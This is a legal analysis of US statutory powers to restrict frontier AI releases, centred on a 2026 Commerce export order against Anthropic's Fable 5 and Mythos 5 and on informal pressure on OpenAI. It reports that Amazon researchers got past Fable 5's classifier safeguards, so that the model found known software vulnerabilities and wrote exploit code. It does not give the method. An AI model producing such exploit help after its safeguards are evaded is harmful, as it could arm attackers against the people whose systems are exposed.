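An AI developer could argue, as TikTok did successfully, that its product falls under the exemption for informational materials. Legion Legaltech has already made this argument in its June 2026 challenge to the Commerce Department's order against Anthropic's models, according to the Harvard Law Review. A model's written answers resemble informational materials, but the Treasury Department applies the exemption to works that already exist, and a model writes each answer after the customer asks. A published file of weights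 does already exist, but the government would argue that it works more like a machine than a book.

### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act does not require a foreign interest or a declared emergency, so it fits a domestic company better than IEEPA does. For its main powers, a president only has to decide that an order is necessary or appropriate to promote the national defence. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, sets out what a president may then do:

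- He may move a government order ahead of a company's other orders.
- He may require a company to accept and perform a contract.
- He may allocate materials, services and facilities on whatever conditions he considers necessary.

The Defense Production Act defines "national defense" broadly. Mehra traces how Congress extended the term from military and atomic programmes to energy, disaster preparation and critical infrastructure, including computer systems. Presidents have used this breadth freely. CBS News reported in *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing* that Trump relied on the Act in 2026 to bring weapons makers together to discuss munitions shortages. In *The Defense Production Act*, a critical essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) calls the Act "a general-purpose tool of presidential economic intervention".

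The Defense Production Act is mainly for getting things made and delivered, while a release restriction stops delivery. The power to allocate comes closest to authorizing such a restriction. A president might assign all of a hosted model's capacity to the government, leaving none for other customers. But to keep a material from the civilian market, he would have to find that it is scarce, as Trump did for meat. A model's danger to the public is unrelated to scarcity, and copying software costs almost nothing.

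A government lawyer would have little support for replying that a hosted model is a service, not a "material", or that the computers running it are scarce. Rozenshtein cites James Baker, a former chief judge of the US military appeals court, who found that presidents had barely used the allocation power since the Korean War. An order that used the power only to keep a product away from the public would look like a pretext.

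### Biden's reporting rules

The first major dispute over using the Defense Production Act for AI was about a reporting requirement. In October 2023 President Biden ordered companies developing the most powerful models to tell the government about their training plans, how they protected the weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do something dangerous. A company that reported everything could still release its model.

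Biden relied on the part of the Act that lets a president collect information to enforce it or to study what American industry can do for national defence. Mehra argues that he stretched this power too far. She finds that presidents had mostly used the Act to deal with shortages of physical goods, while Biden used it to collect information about harms that might never happen. She has made similar objections to other orders by Trump and Biden, including Trump's order to keep meat plants open.

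Her argument about the Act's purpose is stronger than her account of what Biden was trying to prevent. The passages she quotes about discrimination, job losses and labels for AI-generated content come from the order's general introduction and principles. The reporting rules applied to models that could pose serious security risks, such as helping someone design a biological weapon. Those risks are much closer to national defence, and a survey of what such models can do is arguably a study of industrial capability.

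No court settled the dispute, because Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025. Even if Biden's reading was right, it would not help a president stop a release, and he would need to find that power elsewhere in the Act.

### What the government could demand from a developer

In February 2026 the Defense Department threatened to use the Act's stronger powers against Anthropic, whose contract barred the military from using its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Rozenshtein explains that the government's legal position would depend on what it asked for. It could clearly demand that Anthropic serve it first. It would have a weaker but still serious argument for demanding the same model without the contractual limits, because it could say it was changing only the terms of sale.

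Anthropic would argue that the limits are part of its product, and that the government was asking for something the company does not sell to anyone. Some agencies think the Act can force a company to make goods it does not ordinarily supply. Baker disagrees because he thinks Congress would have had to grant that power clearly. The Commerce Department's rules generally let a company refuse an order for something it does not supply, unless the department directs otherwise. Rozenshtein thinks the Act's broad wording on allocation slightly favours the government.

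He thinks forced retraining is much harder to justify. A Claude model without its trained-in safeguards looks like a new product, and making Anthropic build it could raise a First Amendment problem. The government could reply that the Act defines "services" to include developing critical technology.

All these demands would require a company to supply more. Even if a court accepted every one of them, a president would need another argument to use the Act to keep a model off the market.

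The Act's main powers were due to expire at the end of September 2026. Congress appears to have extended them only briefly, in a stopgap funding law that Trump signed early that month. The Trucker's *Surface transportation among projects funded by new CR signed by Trump* (2026) lists "defense production" among the programmes extended, and the National Law Review's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority* (2026) gives December 11 as the law's end date.

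In late October, the administration was still directing money under the Defense Production Act to energy projects, according to Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026). Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026) predicts that Congress will pass full-year funding, another temporary extension or a mix of the two before the December deadline. If the Act lapsed, a president would lose its powers over contracts and allocation but keep its permanent power over foreign investment, which Obama used against Ralls.

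### Closing communications facilities

Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 lets a president close radio stations if he proclaims a war, a threat of war, a public disaster or another national emergency. Much of this wording comes from the 1912 radio law that Woodrow Wilson could cite against the Marconi company. In January 1942, weeks after the attack on Pearl Harbor, Congress added a power to close "any facility or station for wire communication", but only if the president proclaims a war or threat of war involving the United States.

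A hosted model reaches its users through cables, so a president might try to close the data centre that runs it. He would not need to show that any customer was foreign. He could probably also have met the war requirement during the 2026 war against Iran.

The argument depends on treating a data centre as a communications facility. The Act defines wire communication as the transmission of messages, including the incidental equipment and services. A data centre sends and receives messages, but its main work is computation. If owning a computer connected to a network were enough, a president could close almost any office in the country during a threat of war. A court would probably require much clearer statutory language before accepting that. Closing the data centre would also not affect copies of the weights that people had already downloaded.

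### Secrecy orders for inventions

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 would better suit an official worried about a new technology. The patent office can show patent applications to defence agencies. If an agency head concludes that disclosure would harm national security, the office must order the inventor to keep the invention secret and withhold the patent. An order lasts for up to a year, but the government can renew it. An inventor who knowingly disobeys can go to prison for up to two years, while one who obeys can claim compensation.

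The Invention Secrecy Act covers private inventions developed without government money. In 1978 the computer scientist George Davida received a secrecy order for an encryption device he designed at the University of Wisconsin. He and the university protested publicly, and the government withdrew the order within months.

A developer can usually avoid the Invention Secrecy Act by not applying for a patent. AI companies keep their weights and many of their training methods as trade secrets, so an agency may have no application to review. The Act also lets the government order secrecy, not regulate use. A company could keep its methods and weights secret while selling the model's answers to millions of people.

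### What a specific statute looks like

The Atomic Energy Act avoids most of these problems because Congress wrote it for one technology. Under the original 1946 law, the government owned all the material that could fuel a bomb or a reactor. In 1954 Congress let private companies build and run reactors, but only with a licence. The 1954 law also contains the secrecy rules at issue in the *Progressive* case and sets criminal penalties for breaking them.

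To restrict a reactor, the government does not have to declare an emergency, find a foreign customer or show that reactors are scarce. A reactor company, like a drug maker, can therefore dispute only the science. Applicants know in advance which activities need a licence and whom to ask.

Mark and Scher propose the Act as a model for classifying dangerous AI research. They point out that nuclear secrecy began before any law required it. From 1940 the physicist Leo Szilard and others held back papers that might have helped Nazi Germany, including measurements showing that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists made their own measurements, got them wrong and turned to heavy water, but could not get enough of it.

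The comparison with nuclear weapons supports asking Congress for a law, but it does not show that the law would work as well for AI. Nuclear weapons require rare material and large industrial plants, which inspectors can monitor. Training frontier models also requires large data centres, but anyone who obtains the finished weights can copy them in hours. A statute would settle who may stop a release, though officials could still struggle to enforce it.

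### When a detailed law counts as a refusal

Officials who ask Congress for a narrow law can end up with less power than they claimed before. If a detailed law leaves out a power, a court may conclude that Congress refused to grant it, as happened to Truman with the Taft-Hartley Act.

In 1996 the Food and Drug Administration, which had no specific authority over tobacco, decided that nicotine was a drug and that it could therefore regulate tobacco under its general powers. The wording of its statute supported this fairly well. But Congress had passed six laws on tobacco since 1965, dealing with matters such as warnings and advertising, and had rejected bills that would have given the agency this power. The Supreme Court ruled against the agency by five votes to four in *FDA v. Brown & Williamson* (2000). Congress gave the agency authority over tobacco in 2009.

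Kagan used similar reasoning in the tariff case. Other trade laws let a president impose tariffs, but they limit the rate or duration, or require an investigation first. One allows tariffs of up to 15 percent for up to 150 days. She argued that if IEEPA allowed unlimited tariffs, a president could escape all those limits just by identifying a foreign threat.

An American AI developer could use the 2024 TikTok law to make a version of this argument. Congress considered when the government should be able to force software out of app stores and wrote a law for apps controlled by foreign adversaries, so the developer could say that Congress deliberately left American-owned software alone. This is not very persuasive, because legislators were worried about Chinese influence and the collection of users' data, not about what a powerful model could do no matter who had it.

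A future law that required developers to test frontier models and report the results, but did not let officials delay a release, would be much better evidence for the developer. It would show that Congress had considered the danger and chosen a milder response. Congress could prevent that inference by adding a sentence that preserves the government's powers under other laws. Without that sentence, the reporting law might weaken a president's claim to stop a release under an older statute, even if he had supported the law as a first step.

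## The June 2026 order against Anthropic's models

The Commerce Department used a general statute, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, to take Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market. The act lets the department require licences for exports of goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. Congress passed it to give export controls a permanent basis, because the previous export law had lapsed and presidents had run the system under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act for most of the time since 1994. Rozenshtein (2026) points out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the government had used export controls to keep advanced chips from China, but had never enforced them to control access to an AI model.

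### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. Fable 5 was the first model this powerful that the company had made available to the general public, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*. The two share one underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 had strong safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of trusted partners could use it, for defensive cybersecurity.

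Researchers at Amazon, which has invested in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Fortune (2026) reports, citing unnamed sources, that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials, who encouraged him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy did so the same day. He told Bessent that other companies' frontier models also worried him.

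On Friday, June 12, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. The caller mentioned a "national security threat" but gave no details. Anthropic did not comply, and the Commerce letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. By about 10 p.m., users had lost access to Fable 5.

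Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter. Until further notice, Anthropic needed an individual licence to export or transfer either model to any other country, or to provide it to a foreign person anywhere, including in the United States. "Foreign person" excludes US citizens and lawful permanent residents but covers companies incorporated abroad. Some of Anthropic's own staff were foreign persons, so the company had to cut off their access too. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by NewsTimes.

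The next day, Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official had confirmed that Commerce sent the letter. The public did not learn the letter's exact terms until Bloomberg published it on June 16, so lawyers who wrote about the order before then had to guess which law Commerce had used.

### Partial relief and restored access

Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department on June 15, and the two sides negotiated for the next two weeks. On June 23 Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued the government. On June 26 Lutnick sent a second letter lifting the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of approved organizations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's foreign employees. The controls on Fable 5 stayed in place, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", as Axios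 reported.

The Commerce Department withdrew the controls on both models on June 30, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on July 1. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that Lutnick confirmed the change. In return, Anthropic had promised to look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards for releases, and report malicious activity. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) quotes the end of the June 30 letter, in which the department reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

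### Two accounts of the danger

David Sacks, a Trump adviser and former White House AI czar, gave the administration's account on June 13. He wrote that a highly credible partner, trusted by both Anthropic and the government, had shown that users could get past Fable 5's guardrails. The administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and Sacks said Amodei refused. He argued that the flaw could give users a working cyber weapon and that Anthropic had chosen its consumer product over safety. He said officials had acted "reluctantly" and hoped to lift the control once Anthropic fixed the flaw, according to Business Recorder.

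An administration official also said in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own national security systems, which might take a few weeks. Anthropic could not have met that concern by fixing the flaw, because the concern was about the government's preparedness.

Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), defended the order before a House committee in July. He would not confirm that Jassy had raised concerns with the White House. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said, according to S&P Global (2026). He said the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks, and he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the department's unit that tests frontier models.

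Anthropic described the flaw as narrow. On the day of the order, it said that officials had given it only verbal evidence. It said it had seen a demonstration in which the model found a few simple, known software vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find. According to Anthropic, nobody had discovered a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities.

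Later in June, Anthropic tested the claim more carefully and reported that weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability, and all eight other models Anthropic tested could do the same. The company still trained a new classifier, which it said blocked the technique more than 99 percent of the time. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking Lutnick to lift the restrictions, according to Heal Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*.

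The two accounts agree that Amazon's researchers got past a safeguard and that Anthropic kept the model available until the government forced it to stop. In its two public statements, Anthropic did not deny that it had declined to withdraw Fable 5. The dispute is mostly about how serious the flaw was. Anthropic has published much more evidence on that question than the government has, though most of it comes from the company's own tests.

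The government's case doesn't depend entirely on what this one technique produced. Fable 5 is Mythos 5 with safeguards around it, so an official could reasonably worry that someone who had found a small gap would later find a large one. Anthropic itself expected someone to find a universal jailbreak eventually, but said that several layers of defence would make such attacks expensive and easy to detect.

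Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, describes two tests a government could use. It can ask whether a model gives an adversary anything it could not already get elsewhere. Anthropic's defence relied on this test. Or it can ask only whether the model has a dangerous ability, on the ground that nobody can take an ability back once it has spread. Hoefer thinks there is a serious argument for both tests, but notes that the second could cover nearly every frontier model. He found it hard to tell which test the government was applying, because officials had decided in private and the facts were disputed. He also mentions a single-source report that officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said the government never raised the matter.

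### Interim controls on emerging technology

Lutnick relied on two provisions. One was 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), part of the Export Control Reform Act's section on "emerging and foundational technologies". Cremean (2026) notes that the act focuses more on such technologies than earlier export law did, but that economic considerations limit how far the government can go.

The paragraph requires the commerce secretary to control exports of technology that the government has identified as emerging or foundational and as essential to national security. He may use interim controls, and Congress gave the example of informing a person that an export requires a licence. Congress therefore authorized letters of this general kind, so a company that objects only to getting a letter instead of a published rule will probably lose.

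Commerce faces a difficulty because the paragraph covers only technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)". That subsection requires several departments to take part in the identification process and the public to have a chance to comment. The departments must consider whether other countries are developing the same technology, how controls would affect research in the United States, and whether controls would limit the technology's spread.

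Kessler told the House committee that the Anthropic letter had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one, unlike a licence application, which the State, Defense and Energy departments normally review. He was right that Congress let Commerce send a letter without that review, but Commerce still had to identify the technology first. The government could cite a November 2018 notice in which Commerce listed artificial intelligence among 14 categories of technology it might control, but that notice only asked for comments. Unless the government later identified a technology that includes models like Fable 5, it would have trouble defending the order under this paragraph of the statute alone.

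The comparison with other models also matters more here than Sacks's account suggests. If a Chinese model can find the same vulnerabilities, a control on Fable 5 does little to keep that ability from China, and Congress told officials to consider this. Commerce could answer that it was worried about everything the underlying model can do, not just the results of Amazon's test.

Congress also defined "technology" as information necessary for developing, producing or using another item. Mayer Brown points out that Lutnick did not name the items that Anthropic's models were necessary for. The same section of the act bars Commerce from using it to control the informational materials that IEEPA exempts, so a developer could make the argument that worked for TikTok in 2020.

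### Is-informed letters and military intelligence

The other provision was a regulation, 15 C.F.R. § 744.22(b). It lets BIS tell a person that specific exports need a licence because of an unacceptable risk that the items will go to a military-intelligence user, or serve a military-intelligence purpose, in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Lawyers call such a notice an is-informed letter.

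An is-informed letter takes effect at once, binds only the company that receives it, and usually stays private. BIS does not have to publish a proposed rule or collect comments first. It has used these letters fairly regularly to stop shipments of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese customers, and has often followed them with a public rule, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. The chip maker Nvidia received such letters about sales to China as recently as 2025, as HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026) notes.

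The regulation helps Commerce in that it applies to any item subject to the export rules, even if BIS has never put that item on its control list. So Anthropic could not have won simply by showing that no published rule restricted its models.

The order's scope is much harder to justify. The regulation deals with specific exports and a short list of countries, but Lutnick required a licence for every foreign person. A Canadian programmer or a British government researcher needed one as much as a Chinese military officer did. The order cut off the UK's AI Security Institute, which was testing the models at the time, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

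Commerce could defend this breadth by citing the risk of diversion. Anyone can open an account under a false name, and a customer in a friendly country can pass a model's answers to somebody else. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give the government some factual basis for fearing foreign military intelligence, but finds no precedent for basing a worldwide licence requirement on that fear. If the risk of diversion alone justified such a requirement, the list of countries would have almost no effect, because an item can be passed on from anywhere.

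The reported concern about a China-linked group would fit this regulation far better than Amazon's finding does. A safeguard that any user might get around is a general security problem, and no public account of the flaw connects it to a military intelligence service. Lutnick did not say which military-intelligence uses he had in mind.

### What did Anthropic export?

Both provisions apply only to an export or a similar transfer, so Commerce also had to show that letting someone use a model counts as one. An export usually means sending an item out of the country. Under the deemed-export rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States also counts as an export to that person's home country. For example, an American engineer who shows controlled chip designs to a French colleague in California has exported them to France.

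A government lawyer could argue that the export was the model's weights, some of its answers, or any use of the model at all.

Rozenshtein thinks export law fits the models' weights best, because they are the technology itself. But Anthropic kept the weights on its own servers, so a control on them would not affect customers. It would mainly affect foreign employees who work with the weights directly, including some of the people Anthropic needed to repair the safeguards.

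Even that result is uncertain, because the deemed-export rule excludes object code, the machine-readable form of a program. If a court thought that weights resembled object code, Anthropic could share them with foreign staff in the United States without a licence, but would still need one to send them abroad. The Harvard Law Review essay on the order predicts that courts will treat access to weights as a release of technology. That seems more likely, since a researcher who has the weights can study and rebuild the model, but no court has decided the question.

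The administration also had no rule in force on model weights. In May 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind President Biden's rule on them, saying the rule would have stifled American innovation. The department can change its position, but it then needs to explain why one company's model requires a control that it had recently called harmful to the whole industry.

Export rules do not cover published software, meaning software that the public can obtain and pass on freely. The Harvard essay suggests that Anthropic might have used this exception because so many people had access to Fable 5. That looks optimistic, because customers could obtain the model's answers but nobody could download the model. Mythos 5 fits the exception even less well because Anthropic chose who could use it. A developer that publishes its weights for anyone to download would have a much better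 claim.

Rozenshtein has also suggested that some of a model's answers could themselves be technology. If a user asks for help building a hacking tool that already needs an export licence, and the model supplies information necessary to develop it, the model's developer has plainly released that information to the user. This argument does not depend on customers receiving the weights, which they never do.

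This argument also best matches what officials said they feared. But it supports a control on dangerous answers, while Lutnick required a licence for the models themselves, so foreign customers lost access even for harmless tasks such as getting help with a tax form. To justify the broader restriction, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not reliably separate dangerous answers from harmless ones, and the two sides disagreed about whether they could.

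The order makes the most sense if every use of the model by a foreign person counts as an export. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) aptly describes what crosses the border as "access to capability rather than possession of technology".

The department's own rules make this argument difficult. When BIS rewrote its definitions in 2016, it explained that a foreign person who looks at an item has not necessarily received the technology inside it. A release has to reveal the technology, and the possibility of access is not enough. Fable 5's answers do not directly reveal its weights, architecture or code to the person using it. BIS's three advisory opinions had also treated remote use of cloud software as outside the export rules.

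Commerce could reply that users can extract a model's abilities through distillation, in which they send a model huge numbers of questions and train another model on its answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. The Harvard essay answers that the deemed-export rule leaves out object code, even though a skilled programmer can sometimes work backwards from it to source code. By the same reasoning, the risk of distillation should not make every conversation with a model a controlled release.

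The comparison is strong evidence of what the current regulations mean, and an agency has to follow its own regulations until it changes them. But Commerce wrote the definition of a release and could write a broader one. After *Loper Bright*, a court would then have to decide for itself whether the act's phrase "release or transfer" of technology can cover remote use. It might more easily accept a rule about users who copy a model's abilities on a large scale than a rule that treats every prompt as an export.

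### The Remote Access Security Act

In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS control foreigners' remote access to items under its authority. Rozenshtein writes that the House thought the bill necessary because export controls have not traditionally applied to foreigners who use American software over the internet.

A court would probably give one chamber's 2026 vote fairly little weight, because it cannot show what Congress meant when it passed the Export Control Reform Act in 2018. Legislators may vote for a bill to remove doubt about a power they think an agency already has. In *Midwest Oil*, the Supreme Court upheld President Taft's order even though he had later asked for clear authority over public land.

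The House voted to grant the power over remote access, so its vote was not a refusal like the one that hurt President Truman's case. Commerce could even argue that the vote shows the House had no objection. But the Senate had not passed the bill, and the House alone cannot grant a department power.

The bill does support the advisory opinions, and both suggest that before June 2026, people who worked with export law generally understood that it did not cover remote use. A company could rely on that understanding when designing its service, and a judge would want to know why Commerce had abandoned that understanding in a private letter.

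Even if the bill became law, Commerce would have to show that the model itself was an item under its authority. The bill would settle whether Commerce can control remote use, but not whether one flaw in a safeguard justifies a worldwide control.

### How lawyers judged the order

Nobody outside the government who wrote about the order in detail thought the law clearly supported it. Rozenshtein came closest, calling the framework "facially plausible" three days after the order, when Commerce had not yet disclosed its legal grounds. He meant that export law covers intangible technology and that BIS can act by letter. He was much less sure that export law covers remote use, and he described the letter as standardless.

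Just Security accepted that Commerce often sends "is informed" letters, but called the breadth of this one unprecedented. Reddie thought export laws look broad enough to cover AI systems, though their application to hosted models was unsettled. Mayer Brown called it novel to treat a model, or access to one, as something Commerce could control. The Harvard essay was the most sceptical, calling it "a considerable stretch" to treat a user's exchange with the model as a release.

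Their views differ less than these labels suggest. Those who found the authority plausible mostly addressed whether export law can ever apply to AI models, while those who found it strained mostly addressed whether answering a prompt is an export. A judge could agree with both groups, holding that Commerce can control the weights and some dangerous answers but striking down this order because it covered every use by every foreign person.

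Members of Congress objected more to the procedure. In a June 18 letter (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026), House members called the order a significant new application of export authority and questioned what it meant for other AI developers. At the July hearing, Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the committee, complained that the administration was making major policy through private letters to single companies. Kessler said he expected more rules on frontier releases but did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

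Some observers also suspected that the administration was punishing Anthropic, which was already suing the Pentagon for labelling it a supply-chain risk. Rozenshtein noted that the government reportedly had no plans to control other models with similar abilities. Proof of a punitive motive would support a claim that officials retaliated against a company for its speech, but it would not affect whether the Export Control Reform Act covers remote use.

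### Why no court ruled

Anthropic had the most obvious right to challenge the order but chose to negotiate. It wanted its models back quickly, and a few weeks earlier it had filed confidentially to sell shares to the public.

Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, sued in federal court in Washington, DC. It had built its platform on Anthropic's models, and its developers included Canadians working in Canada, to whom Anthropic could no longer provide Fable 5 without a licence. Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", saying it could not regain the ground it was losing to competitors. It asked the court to cancel the order and said it would seek an injunction in the meantime.

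Legion claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5 and argued that the order exceeded the government's powers under the Export Control Reform Act and other statutes, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026). The government would probably have replied that Lutnick had given his order to Anthropic, not to Legion, and that Legion's American staff lost access only because Anthropic shut the models down for everyone. But the order directly covered Legion's Canadian developers, which made that reply much weaker.

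The Export Control Reform Act also made it harder for Legion to win. Companies usually challenge a federal agency under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets a court set aside an action that exceeds the agency's authority or that the agency has not reasonably explained. Congress exempted the Export Control Reform Act from those rules. A company can still argue that officials violated the Constitution or did something the statute plainly does not allow, but judges rarely accept the statutory argument unless the agency's error is very clear. Legion might therefore have lost even if the doubts about remote use would have been enough to win an ordinary challenge.

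The court never ruled on these questions. Anthropic restored Fable 5 eight days after Legion filed its complaint, and Legion then dropped the suit. Federal courts decide only live disputes, and there was no longer an order for a judge to cancel.

Legion could have tried to continue the case. A defendant does not automatically end a lawsuit by stopping the challenged conduct, because it could resume that conduct once the judge dismissed the case. Commerce had expressly reserved the right to reimpose the controls on Anthropic, which would have helped Legion make this argument. But Legion had its software working again and would have been paying for a long case about an order that no longer affected it.

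Diana Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said the suit was about whether an agency could cut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process", according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). The government says it did have evidence, but no judge examined it or decided whether the act covers a hosted model. Commerce can therefore send the next developer a similar letter and defend it with the same arguments.

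## Requests, voluntary reviews and pressure in place of orders

Two weeks after the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic, federal officials delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 without issuing an order. They asked the company to limit the launch, and it agreed. A request needs no legal authority, but if officials threaten to punish a refusal, a court may treat the request as an order, and the government must then defend it as one.

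### DNA research and cryptography papers

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, and some of them feared that an engineered microbe might escape and cause disease. In 1974 biologists voluntarily paused the riskiest experiments. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, issued safety guidelines that ruled out some experiments and set four levels of laboratory containment for the rest.

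NIH had no power over biologists in general, so it made following the guidelines a condition of its grants. It later cut funding to Martin Cline, a researcher in Los Angeles who had tried gene therapy on two patients abroad without the required approval.

Companies that took no federal money could ignore the guidelines. A federal committee examined whether existing laws, including one against the spread of communicable disease, could cover them. It reported in 1977 that no existing law clearly covered all the research, and it recommended a new one. Congress considered several bills but passed none.

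Most companies followed the guidelines anyway. Some asked NIH for permission to grow engineered bacteria in batches of more than ten litres. A company that ignored the accepted standard would have had a weaker defence in court after an accident, and could have prompted stricter laws. In 1977, Cambridge, Massachusetts, made the guidelines binding on every laboratory in the city.

The National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, tried something similar with cryptography. After university researchers began publishing work on codes, the agency's director warned that some of it could harm national security. In 1981 a study group convened by the American Council on Education proposed that authors send their papers to the NSA before publication. The agency would be able to ask for changes, but authors could publish regardless. George Davida, a member of the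 group who had received a secrecy order for his encryption device in 1978, dissented.

In 1989 Xerox sent the NSA a paper by one of its researchers, Ralph Merkle, describing new ciphers. The agency asked Xerox not to publish it, and Xerox, a large government contractor, complied. But a copy had reached John Gilmore, a programmer with no such ties, and he posted it online.

Frontier AI developers are more like Xerox than Gilmore. There are only a few of them, and several sell to the government, so officials have a good chance of getting what they ask for. Officials have much less influence over someone who already has a copy of a model's weights.

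### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on June 2, ten days before the Anthropic letter. It gave the Treasury, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency 60 days to design a voluntary framework for "covered frontier models". The NSA's director decides which models qualify, using classified tests of their hacking and other cyber abilities.

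A developer that takes part may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and may work with officials to choose those partners. The order sets no limit on how long the public may have to wait after that limited release. An earlier draft allowed 90 days for the review, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), but Trump rejected it because he worried that it would hold back innovation.

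The order adds that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for releasing them. But another clause leaves agencies with whatever authority they have under other laws, and Commerce claimed to be using such authority when it wrote to Anthropic. The order also creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, so a developer could not sue just because officials took 40 days instead of 30.

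The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says the order stops short of formal licensing. It warns that the review could miss dangerous models if major developers decline to take part, or if 30 days is too short to find the risks.

### The GPT-5.6 delay and what followed

On June 26 OpenAI announced that, at the government's request, it was releasing GPT-5.6 first to a small group of trusted partners, and that it had told the government who they were. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news", because the company had planned to release the model to everyone that day. On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, quotes all three statements.

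The framework was not due until August 1, so officials made this request before finishing the procedure for reviewing models. They also asked for more than the order describes. Trusted partners already had GPT-5.6, but the public had to wait another twelve days.

The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August. On October 13, Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that the framework was still unpublished, leaving it unclear which models it covers, who may read it, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

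On September 29 Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord covering internal controls, outside auditors and board committees. Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. He said he would appoint someone to oversee it, and on October 4 he named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force". The Federal Trade Commission could still act against a company that breaks the accord if the company has deceived its customers.

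### Is this a licensing system?

The Center for American Progress argues that the administration now decides, without a statute, what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can use it. It accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a model, and that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It objects mainly to the secrecy. It points out that officials could give one political party early access to a powerful model and refuse the other, and nobody outside would know.

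The libertarian Cato Institute also dislikes formal licensing, but thinks this informal approach could be worse. Londoño (2026), in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, calls it "a licensing system in disguise". The Food and Drug Administration follows an established process, bases its decisions on specific risks and is overseen by Congress, whereas Anthropic had to negotiate in private over evidence that the government had not published.

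Londoño also argues that companies that refuse the voluntary tests will probably face retaliation. The Anthropic case does not really show that, because the company said it had worked with officials to test Fable 5 before the release. It got into trouble after refusing to withdraw the model. Other developers could reasonably conclude that refusing a request is risky and that taking part in the review would not protect them.

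The Brennan Center, a legal research institute, writes that developers can apparently release a model over the government's objections, but they know that they could face legal and financial consequences. It is also unclear who in the government has the final say. The June order gave the Commerce Department only a consulting role in designing the tests, yet the department stopped Fable 5.

The administration answers that participation is voluntary, as the order states. This is a good legal answer, because the order did not require OpenAI to get a licence. The company could have opened GPT-5.6 to everyone on June 26 unless Commerce or another agency had ordered it not to.

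The critics describe what happened in practice more accurately, since OpenAI waited for the government's approval. But they are generalizing from two companies in one summer. The framework is also unpublished, so it is hard to judge whether it limits what officials can ask for or gives them more discretion.

### When the law treats a request as an order

Officials may criticize what people say and ask them to stop, but the First Amendment forbids officials to use threats to suppress speech they could not lawfully ban.

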